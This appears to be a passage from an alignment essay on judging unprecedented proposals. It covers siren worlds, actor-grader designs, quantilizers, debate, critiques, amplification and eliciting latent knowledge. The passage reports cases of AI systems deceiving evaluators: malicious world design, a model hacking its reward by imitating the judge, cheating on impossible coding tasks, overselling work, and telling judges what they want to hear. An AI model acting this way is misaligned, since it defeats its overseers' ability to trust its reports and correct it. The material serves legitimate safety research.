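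To do this, she needs to know two things that are hard to find out for unprecedented proposals. The first is the amount of noise. She can estimate it for familiar proposals by comparing past ratings with results, but no such record exists for the implant. If she thinks the noise is 1 when it is really 2, she will multiply a rating of 4 by 0.5 and treat it as worth 2, when it is worth 0.8.

The other is the value of the average proposal, which the example set to zero. One of Muehlhauser's readers pointed out that it is not obvious what to assume here. Suppose zero now means leaving things as they are, and the average proposal to alter people's emotions would make life worse, at −1. Discounting then pulls each rating towards −1 instead of towards zero:

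−1 + 0.2 × (4 − (−1)) = 0

An enthusiastic rating of 4 for the implant would leave her with no reason to prefer it to doing nothing.

Developers might try to learn how much to discount high ratings by studying half-familiar proposals. People sometimes rate one of these highly, then think about it carefully and decide they were wrong. Developers could train a system to find a pattern in these reversals and extend it to proposals so strange that careful thought would not expose the mistake. This seems worth trying, but nobody could check whether the pattern still held for those proposals.

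### Siren worlds

The errors so far have been accidents. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a system that looks for them. In his thought experiment, people confine a malicious AI so tightly that it can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors. If the inspectors approve a world, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI therefore designs a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but contains terrible suffering, hidden in details too complex for anyone to examine. An inspector may find this world odd at first. As she looks more closely, it seems to confirm her half-formed ideas about a good life, and she becomes convinced that it has taught her what she values.

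Armstrong then considers the case where no AI designs the world. Siren worlds are still among the possible worlds, so an unlimited search for the world that inspectors rate highest could find one. It could also find a *marketing world*, which has no hidden malice but puts all its resources into seeming good. People there might keep announcing how happy they are in case an inspector is listening. A marketing version of the implant might give couples a blissful first month but make the next thirty years worse, if evaluators read the part about the first month most carefully.

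A made-up example shows why the size of the search matters. The proposals are familiar ones, with noise of 0.5, except that one in 10,000 is a siren, which evaluators rate at 10 although its true value is −5. The evaluator always picks the highest-rated proposal.

| Number of drafts | Chance that the winner is a siren | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.2 |
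| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −1.9 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | −5.0 |

Sirens are equally rare in every row, but a larger search is more likely to include at least one, and a single siren is enough to win.

Critics replied that the highest-rated world is still the best choice. They argued that ratings are our best estimate of value, so a lower-rated world should be worse on average, and that Armstrong had given no reason to expect the top-rated world to be terrible. The formula for the optimizer's curse partly supports them. If the proposals are unprecedented and the rating errors follow a bell curve, the top-rated of 10 drafts averages a rating of 3.4 and a true value of 0.7, while the top-rated of 1,000 averages a rating of 7.2 and a true value of 1.4. The larger search therefore produces a better draft on average, although the rating overstates that draft's value by more.

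Armstrong answered that effort that goes into seeming good can't also go into being good. If people want apples but the inspectors count bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples.

The disagreement is largely about rare and extreme errors. If the worst overratings are only a few times larger than typical ones, as with a bell curve, searching longer helps. But if a few proposals can get almost any rating regardless of their value, searching long enough will find them. Nobody has measured how extreme people's errors about unprecedented outcomes can be, so assuming they follow a bell curve would be rash.

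Armstrong suggests searching less, which people could do by accepting the first proposal that seems good enough. In the example, an evaluator who takes the first draft she rates above 2 gets an average true value of about 1.9, with only a 0.3% chance of picking a siren. People could also limit the options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about humanity's future allow 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, worlds. Armstrong thinks these would probably include an acceptable world and no marketing worlds, as long as none of the decisions puts an approval-seeking AI in charge.

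### Human values in unfamiliar situations

Machine learning systems often make mistakes in situations unlike those they were trained on, a problem called *distribution shift*. They are also vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to cause a mistake, such as a photograph with changes too faint for people to notice. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, sees no reason why human values should be free of these problems. People's values developed in a narrow range of circumstances, and Dai suspects that their value judgments outside that range may be close to random.

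Dai illustrates this with a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures who seem sentient. Is it acceptable for the player to turn the game off? Does it matter if she saves it first but never intends to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere? Most people have no settled view on these questions. Refusing to turn anything off is not a safe default, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

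An AI system could exploit such weaknesses while sincerely trying to help. If it searches for whatever people would like most, it is in effect searching for adversarial examples to their values. It might find a new addiction or a very persuasive but wrong moral argument. Manipulating people is also easier than protecting them from manipulation, because a manipulative system can check whether people have accepted the values it promotes. A protective system has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

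Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it looks. People's quick reactions may be badly wrong in strange situations, but people can also reason explicitly and recognise when they don't understand a situation well enough to judge it. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but notes that both can be wrong in the same direction. Cults show that other people can already get past these checks, and a powerful AI system would presumably be better at it.

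Another objection is that a person's values cannot be wrong by their own standard, so someone who truly loves an outcome has not made a mistake. Dai replies that if people's responses to very strange options are close to random, it does not seem right to treat those responses as their real values. This reply is plausible for a verdict that flips when someone rewords the question, but less convincing for a stable reaction that people still endorse after long reflection.

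Dai offers an analogy rather than a measurement. People have adapted their values to cities, contraception and the internet without their judgement becoming random, though they had decades to adjust, and nobody had picked these changes from millions of candidates for their appeal. If Dai is right about sufficiently strange outcomes, the fraction in the formula falls to zero for them, and even the highest rating is no evidence of value.

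### Systems that aim at good evaluations

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, argues that developers create much of this danger themselves. Many plans for aligning AI combine an *actor*, which proposes plans, with a *grader*, which evaluates them. If the actor's only goal is a high grade, it will look for the plan that gets the highest grade, even if that plan works by fooling the grader. The developers have then built an actor that tries to fool the grader, and the grader has to resist it.

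Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about doing things she would judge to be hard work, and then he would have a reason to deceive her whenever that was easier than studying. If she instead made him care about working hard, he might still misjudge how much revision he needs, but he would gain nothing by fooling her.

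Turner objects to a finished system that cares about the ratings themselves, but not to using ratings in training. Rewarding a system for good plans might lead it to care about what makes them good. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. The objection also applies to systems that choose each step by how highly a person would rate it, though Turner thinks the danger is small if there are only a few possible steps.

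Shah agrees that searching for high grades is risky but doubts that the alternative avoids the problem. The mother still has to instil the right value, which she can only do by judging what the boy does. She might accidentally teach him to value difficult tasks, so that he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer who wants a system to make diamonds might reward it for producing convincing pictures of diamonds, and so teach it to value pictures. Shah thinks both designs depend on people evaluating plans accurately, so a developer who could instil the right values would nearly have a reliable grader too.

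Turner replies that values do not have to be perfect. A person whose love for her mother has a few gaps does not search for them, whereas an actor that wants high grades searches for every gap in the grader. Shah agrees that small errors in a system's values may do little harm, but argues that larger ones can be just as dangerous, because the system will use all its intelligence to pursue the wrong values.

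Turner seems right that it is better not to give a system a reason to look for evaluators' mistakes, but evaluation still needs to be reliable. Suppose a system cares only about couples' welfare and sends evaluators a thousand honest designs for the implant. If the evaluators choose the design they rate highest, the optimizer's curse still applies.

Training on ratings may also teach a system to mislead evaluators, even if it has no explicit wish for approval. Experiments by Wen and colleagues in 2024 seemed to show this, because people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained on human feedback. Later work attributed that result largely to faults in the set-up. When researchers fixed the faults and used a newer model, training made its answers more accurate. The experiments are no longer good evidence about current systems, but training on ratings still creates an incentive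 to mislead evaluators.

Research into reading a system's internal reasoning might help both sides of the dispute. If researchers could do this, they could check whether the system proposed a plan because it expected the plan to work or because it had found a weakness in the grader. Shah and one of Turner's defenders agreed that this could make a plan trustworthy even if nobody could predict all its consequences. For the implant, such a check could rule out a deliberate trick, but an honest system might still be wrong about what shared moods are like.

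### Keeping to familiar options

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a system that limits how hard it searches. It starts from a *base distribution*, a source of ordinary proposals that people consider reasonably safe, such as those a team of human engineers would write. It ranks these proposals by rating and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* (the top 1% if *q* = 0.01), rather than always taking the highest-rated one.

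This gives a guarantee about harm that does not require anyone to know which proposals are harmful. Let the cost of a proposal be any measure of harm that is never below zero. Picking from the top fraction *q* makes each proposal at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Each proposal's contribution to the average cost can therefore grow by at most the same factor:

expected cost of the quantilizer's choice ≤ average cost in the base distribution ÷ *q*

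With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 100 times the average harm from picking an ordinary proposal at random. In the siren example, where one proposal in 10,000 is a siren, the quantilizer picks a siren 1% of the time. Its choices have an average true value of about 2.3, compared with −1.9 for the most approved of 10,000 drafts.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If an AI model that has learned to please evaluators writes the ordinary proposals, sirens may already be common among them. Even if the risk of picking a siren is only 1% per use, someone who used this quantilizer 100 times would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. A quantilizer also can't favour good surprises over bad ones. If one in a billion of the engineers' proposals is for an excellent mood implant, the quantilizer will pick it, on average, at most once in ten million tries.

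In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut recommends that AI systems recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and then ask for help or do something known to be safe. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase in the way. Its training gives it no evidence about whether breaking the vase is good, bad or irrelevant, so it could not work out what to do just by being more intelligent.

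Recognising unfamiliar situations is difficult in practice. Plaut and his colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during an AI agent's training. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let agents hand control to an expert when uncertain. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random, perhaps because moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than those methods usually have to detect.

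Results with language models were more encouraging. The team told 12 models working on 144 tasks when to quit, for example if they could not rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. It is unclear whether quitting raised the safety scores or whether the instructions just focused the models on safety.

Plaut and his colleagues also proved that an agent can learn to perform nearly as well as a human mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes can't be undone. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one applies to others like it. Both assumptions are doubtful for the implant. Evaluators disagree about which past cases it resembles, and a system optimised for approval could make it sound familiar. The mentor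 would also be no better prepared than the agent, because nobody has experienced the outcome.

Plaut describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem for an agent without a mentor. The agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, with no evidence about which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only find out by acting and cannot undo a mistake.

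Liaw and Plaut (2026) avoid this problem by assuming that value cannot change suddenly as situations become less familiar. Suppose a familiar outcome is worth +2 and value can fall by at most 1 for each step away from it. An outcome one step away is worth at least +1, but an outcome five steps away could be as bad as −3. Their algorithm explores outcomes near the familiar one, where mistakes do limited harm, and declines to act on those too far away. It therefore never finds the distant outcomes that would have been good.

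Every rule in this group tends to reject excellent unprecedented proposals. In the example with 10,000 proposals of each kind, about 228 familiar and 228 unprecedented ones have a true value above 2. The evaluator who discounts correctly and requires a discounted rating above 2 approves 127 familiar proposals, most of them very good, and almost certainly misses all 228 of the excellent unprecedented ones. Her ratings do not contain enough information to pick them out, so her decisions are still rational. If the noise in her ratings of unprecedented proposals were halved, from 2 to 1, she could multiply those ratings by 0.5 instead of 0.2. About 23 unprecedented proposals would then pass, with an average true value of 2.2.

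## Using AI systems to help people judge unfamiliar proposals

An evaluator who halved the noise in her ratings would approve some of the excellent unprecedented proposals that she now misses. AI systems could help her by checking details, looking for flaws or debating each other in front of her. But researchers developed these methods of scalable oversight mostly for work that is too long or too technical for a person to check. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. After four years of work, twelve referees still could not certify that the proof was correct. More checkers would have helped them, but it is less obvious what would help someone judge an experience that nobody has had.

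### Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI model, and developers then train the model to give the team's answer by itself. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the method, which would work like this for the mood implant:

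1. A person considers whether regulators should approve the implant, and thinks of a smaller question that would help, such as how often surgeons would have to replace the device.
2. A copy of the model answers the smaller question. The person asks other copies more questions and combines their answers into a verdict.
3. Developers train the model to predict the team's verdict directly.
4. The person works with copies of the improved model, so the team can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

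If all goes well, the final model behaves roughly like an enormous team of copies of that person. This assumes that people can split hard questions into easier ones and combine the answers.

A computer program did the splitting in the 2018 experiments, so they did not test that assumption. On five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The training can therefore work when somebody already knows a good way to split the task.

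A question about how often the device would fail splits easily into questions about its battery, its electrodes and infections. "How good would it be to share moods?" splits into questions about closeness, privacy and confusion over whose mood is whose, but these are still about something nobody has felt. Christiano and colleagues explain that the way the person combines the smaller answers implicitly sets the standard for a good answer, and that combining them usually involves value judgements as well as facts. A person who badly misjudges how it feels to be watched will pass that error on to the whole team.

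In *recursive reward modelling*, developers train an assistant on a task that people can judge, use it to help people judge a harder task, and repeat the process. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) gives the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters, and a person rates the novel with their help. Assistants for the implant could summarise the surgical risks or check the statistics from animal trials.

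The method assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, and that the evaluators have split the evaluation without leaving anything out. If they miss some aspect of the outcome, the new system might change that aspect in any way. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI agent propose how to split the evaluation and another look for omissions. This could help a lot with the implant. The evaluator who never considered that wearers might lose track of whose mood is whose could learn of that possibility from an agent that had read more widely, though she would still have to decide how bad it would be.

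### Critiques written by AI systems

A simpler kind of help is a critique, in which an AI system lists the flaws it finds in a proposal for the evaluator to read before deciding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critiques sometimes included problems that didn't exist.

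Their own experiments used weaker AI models to judge whether stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles were right. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Judges in those pairings accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. A single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

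An improvement of that size would be valuable. The evaluator from earlier approved 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones. When 30% of all proposals were good, 63% of the ones she approved were good. If critiques lowered her approval rate for bad proposals from 20% to 12%, that share would rise to 74%.

But critics made no difference in the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues think that critiques help only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims rather than just noting them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are plausible, and they distinguish fairly well between the questions about the implant that a critic can help with and those it can't. If a critic objects that the implant has no off switch, the evaluator can check the design. If it objects that feeling watched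 would be much worse than she imagines, she can't check that, and she has no reason to think the critic is a better judge of it than she is.

People also respond to AI help in ways that can undo its benefits. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 participants difficult questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on what to look up. Both groups were more confident in its answers afterward, even when they were wrong.

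Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging study from 2022, in which people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The original gain may have come largely from people answering when they knew something and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy is sensible for a quiz, but it works only if the person knows the answer or the model gives the right one.

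### Debate before a human judge

In *debate*, two AI systems argue and a person decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Both systems receive a question, such as whether regulators should approve the implant.
2. Each states an answer. They are free to agree.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge decides which system gave the most useful true information.
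5. Developers reward the winner at the loser's expense, and repeat this until both systems argue well.

The central assumption of debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth and expose the opponent's errors.

A short debate can settle a question far too large for the judge to answer alone. Suppose one system, Alice, gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. Her opponent, Bob, asks for the count in each half of the range, and at least one of these figures must be false. Bob points to a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting the primes. In theory, debate between ideal players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of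 memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a finished answer can settle the problems in NP, which researchers believe is a much smaller class.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate helps the traveller because she can rank the two destinations once she has the facts. The implant's evaluators may be unable to rank their options even with the facts.

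They also note that people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their own experiment, debaters argued about which digit an image showed and uncovered six of its pixels as evidence, and a simple program's accuracy at identifying the digit rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. For now, nobody can reveal such evidence about what shared moods are like.

In 2024 experiments with language models, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the passage the questions were about, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains when judges could see everything. Elasky and colleagues think some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence in the hidden passage. Debaters could not find such evidence about living with the implant, because nobody has done so.

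### Results with human judges and in training

More recent studies tested debate on people who began with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims before and after questioning either two opposed AI debaters or a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) ran five experiments, with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

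| Study | Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |

Debate clearly helped in both studies. The comparison with a single adviser somewhat overstates its benefit, since that adviser was wrong half the time. An accuracy of 57.6% is also still low, because guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Judges who felt sure after a debate did better. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but that left little more than a quarter of the judgements.

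Voting also helped, but discussion among the judges added nothing. A vote can cancel out mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but not one that they all make. When the judges were AI models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

Debate may be most useful during training, where it could stop a system from learning to exploit its evaluators. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Well before training ended, almost all its answers included text written to look as if it came from the judge or a critic, and its accuracy was falling. When a second copy of the model criticised each answer, accuracy peaked at 74.7%,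 compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%.

In early trials, the critics won by writing at great length, so the team limited critiques to 150 words. When the team weakened the judge, critics made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues caution that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one in value judgements than in mathematics.

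Nearly all these experiments used questions with a known right answer, since researchers need one to score the judges. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead used 145 moral and other subjective questions. They described to each of four models a judge designed to conflict with the model's earlier answer, then let the model choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favor. They were more persuasive when they defended their earlier answers, but a different model rated their arguments for the opposite side more highly. Without right answers, nobody could tell whether the debates led to better decisions. In the case of the implant, a debater that learned how much a regulator valued privacy might argue for whichever side the regulator would favor.

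### Arguments with hidden flaws

A dishonest debater can break an argument into pieces so difficult that an honest opponent cannot find the flaw, even if both know that there is one. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose in early experiments with debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules to deal with it:

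1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim, such as that the implant would benefit most couples, and splits it into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice has hidden it so well that neither of them can locate it, he can give her claims low probabilities, and she cannot show which probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does. An honest Alice can win too, but only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn its conclusion. A 2026 revision of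 the paper corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

The earlier calculation about the implant looks unstable, because moving 10 percentage points from closeness to feeling watched changed its total from +2 to −1. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it provides no way to tell the true ones from the false ones. Rejecting them is safe if the implant is bad, but it would also rule out a good implant whose supporters had no more stable argument. The last step still needs a person who can judge the final claim. If that claim is "being felt by a partner all day is tolerable", splitting it further may not make it easier to judge.

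### Getting a model to report what it knows

A model may contain information about an outcome that its proposal leaves out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a model to report that information truthfully. In the standard example, a diamond sits in a guarded room, and a model called the predictor forecasts what a camera there will show. Developers then train a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

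Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. A reporter that faithfully translates the information in the predictor will answer that the diamond is gone. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, a reporter that gives whatever answer a person watching the camera would believe, in this case that the diamond is still there. Developers can only train reporters on questions that people can already answer, and the two kinds of reporter may give identical answers to those questions.

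The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals for getting an honest reporter. The center gave 32 prizes, but also described how each main approach could fail. One approach is based on an imagined series of thefts in which the screen goes up faster and faster, until it goes up between two frames of the film. A human simulator would report the first nine thefts and then report that the diamond was safe, although hardly anything had changed. Developers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too. These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic, so an approach that fails one might still work in practice.

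The predictor might forecast that couples with the implant would smile at researchers but fight at home. A human simulator would still report that they were happy, because an evaluator reading their questionnaires would think so. An honest reporter would report the fighting, exposing a marketing version of the implant before anyone wore it.

A reporter could not provide information the model lacked. A model might predict how often couples would quarrel and how badly they would sleep without containing any information about how bad it is to feel watched. Developers would also struggle to train a reporter on that question, because nobody could supply the correct answers.

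### Could these methods show how good a new experience would be?

All these methods can reduce which-ignorance, or ignorance of what will happen. They help less when more of an evaluator's error comes from other sources. In the previous example, the evaluator judged 10,000 unprecedented proposals, of which about 228 were excellent, with noise of 2. Suppose this noise combines prediction errors and valuation errors that are unrelated to each other, and AI assistance removes all the prediction errors. She still discounts her ratings correctly and approves only proposals with a discounted rating above 2.

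| Share of the noise variance from valuation errors | Noise that remains | Proposals she approves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 228 |
| 25% | 1 | 23 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Perfect predictions would greatly help people judge a new way to prevent migraines, because they already know how bad migraines are. For the implant, valuation errors probably make up much of the noise, so perfect predictions might not lead her to approve any excellent proposals. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI systems can also reduce valuation errors.

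AI systems may be able to help people judge an unfamiliar proposal by finding similar experiences, which give some evidence about what the proposal would be like. An evaluator on her own would probably think of only two or three, but an AI system could search millions of personal accounts. It might find people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own skin when they see someone else touched, or carers who have spent years attending closely to another person's moods. A critic could then point out how each experience differs from the proposed one.

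AI systems could also write better descriptions of proposals. If people imagine new experiences badly partly because they leave out details, a system could describe an ordinary day with the implant to the evaluator, including the meeting she has to run while her husband is at the dentist. This might also reduce focalism, as writing down their plans did for football fans. But a well-written description can also make a bad proposal attractive, so she should ask a second system to describe the worst day she could plausibly have with the implant.

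The best argument for optimism is that people can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like, as they often do when they rely on other people's judgments of it. If a model could accurately predict what the first wearers would say about the implant, evaluators could rely on its predictions in the same way, without having to imagine the experience. Researchers could test such a model on experiences that first became available after its training data ended, by comparing its predictions with what people later reported. Accurate predictions across many kinds of experience would be good evidence that the model could be trusted on new ones.

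But that record would come from experiences people had already tried. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with training AI systems on easier tasks and hoping that the skill carries over to harder ones. If developers cannot evaluate the harder task, they cannot directly measure whether it has. A model that had correctly predicted how people would feel about virtual reality and a new antidepressant might still be wrong about shared moods, and nobody would find out until somebody wore the implant. Even an accurate prediction might show only that wearers would come to want different things, as Nadia would.

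The other methods are less promising because they rely on a person's judgement at the end. Someone has to combine the smaller answers, check the critic's objection or decide who won the debate. Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting a task helps only if people find the parts easier to judge than the whole. This is usually true of factual questions about the implant. But a person who has never experienced a partner feeling their boredom may find "How bad is it when your partner can feel that you are bored?" no easier to answer than whether to approve the device, even though it is a smaller question.

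AI assistance can therefore probably reduce valuation errors a little, mostly through comparisons and predicted testimony. Evaluators would have trouble telling how large the reduction is, so they would not know how much less to discount their ratings.

### When human judgement is systematically wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, writing at the UK's AI Security Institute, focus mainly on using AI systems to research whether future AI systems are safe. They argue that this research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and that it could produce convincing but mistaken safety assessments even if no system is trying to deceive anyone.

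Science has often recovered from such mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 persuaded them otherwise. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may not be able to correct the mistake. The implant falls between these cases, since a failed trial would harm a few couples, whereas a failed constitution could harm a whole country.

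Errors in AI-written research may also be harder to catch than errors in human research, because they may not look like human mistakes, reviewers may have far more material to read, and some arguments may use concepts that people cannot understand. These are predictions, but there is already evidence that AI systems present their own work too favourably. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, models that oversold unfinished work, and tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, because people can check a proof or run the code. The implant's evaluators would have no such check on a claim about how good shared moods are.

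Using many AI systems would not necessarily solve this, because systems with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose that ten AI analyses put the implant's value at +10 on average, that each has a typical error of 20, and that evaluators have no other evidence. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is 20 ÷ √10, or about 6.3, and the chance that the implant is worth having is about 94%. If any two of the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average is

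20 × √(0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 10) ≈ 18.1

and the chance falls to about 71%. Ten analyses are then hardly better than one, which would have given 69%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence like this. Evaluators would also have to guess the correlation, since they could not compare the ten errors until they knew the implant's true value.

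Debate at least allows a system to answer that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits ignorance, provided it can defend that answer against its opponent. If Alice argues that no existing evidence shows whether couples would find the implant intimate or oppressive, Bob has to produce some. Alice might well deserve to win that debate. But a judge who accepted this argument too readily would never learn anything from a debate, while never accepting it would teach both systems to sound certain.

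## Approving each step instead of the final outcome

If nobody can judge what life with the implant would be like, perhaps approval shouldn't depend on that judgment. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that people rate an AI system's next action instead of the future it might lead to. In his example, an agent called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this an *approval-directed agent*, in contrast to a *goal-directed agent*, which takes whatever action it expects to achieve its goal.

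A goal-directed agent told to improve marriages might conclude that the implant would improve them, and look for ways to give it to as many people as possible. An approval-directed agent would consider whether Hugh would want it to take each smaller step, such as ordering a battery test or writing to a surgeon, so Hugh would never have to rate a world in which most couples have the implant.

### Why rate actions?

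Christiano argues that only an extremely intelligent evaluator could rate the whole future of the world, whereas ordinary people can rate a simple agent's next action. They could then use simple agents as assistants when rating more capable ones.

He also expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do a half-hearted job and Hugh will probably notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people would change the goal if they found it. Developers also have to decide less in advance, since Arthur can handle an unforeseen situation by doing whatever Hugh would approve of, including asking Hugh.

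Hugh's ratings still have to reflect how bad the possible results are. Suppose Arthur can drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing or take a detour, and he expects Hugh to know whether the bridge would collapse. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and any other action 0, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur takes the bridge. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and the detour 0.995, Arthur takes the detour, because the bridge's expected rating is still 0.99. Hugh can choose sensible numbers here because he knows that falling into a river is much worse than being late, but he doesn't know how bad it is to feel watched by a partner's implant.

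Christiano accepts that Arthur, the AI agent, can only do what looks good to both it and Hugh, the human who rates its actions. In chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Hugh might also overrate actions he doesn't understand, and an agent looking for high ratings could find such actions. To prevent this, Christiano proposes letting Hugh's approval guide Arthur's reasoning as well as its actions. Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes, so Arthur would not carry one out.

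Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that the training methods Christiano suggested would work well, but thinks the idea may be worth saving. Following Abram Demski, he restates it as a choice between Hugh's rating before the agent acts and his rating afterward. An agent that wants a high rating afterward can get one by brainwashing Hugh. If it consults Hugh as he is now, that plan scores badly, because he does not want to be brainwashed. Using evaluators' present ratings would also stop an agent from giving them the implant just so that they come to like it.

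Byrnes sees two problems with this. An agent considers far too many plans for a person to read, so a learned imitation of Hugh has to rate them, and the imitation may differ from Hugh in ways that matter. The imitation is also limited by what Hugh knows, so it can't judge an idea in physics that he has never heard of. Even a perfect imitation couldn't judge what shared moods are worth if Hugh has no idea.

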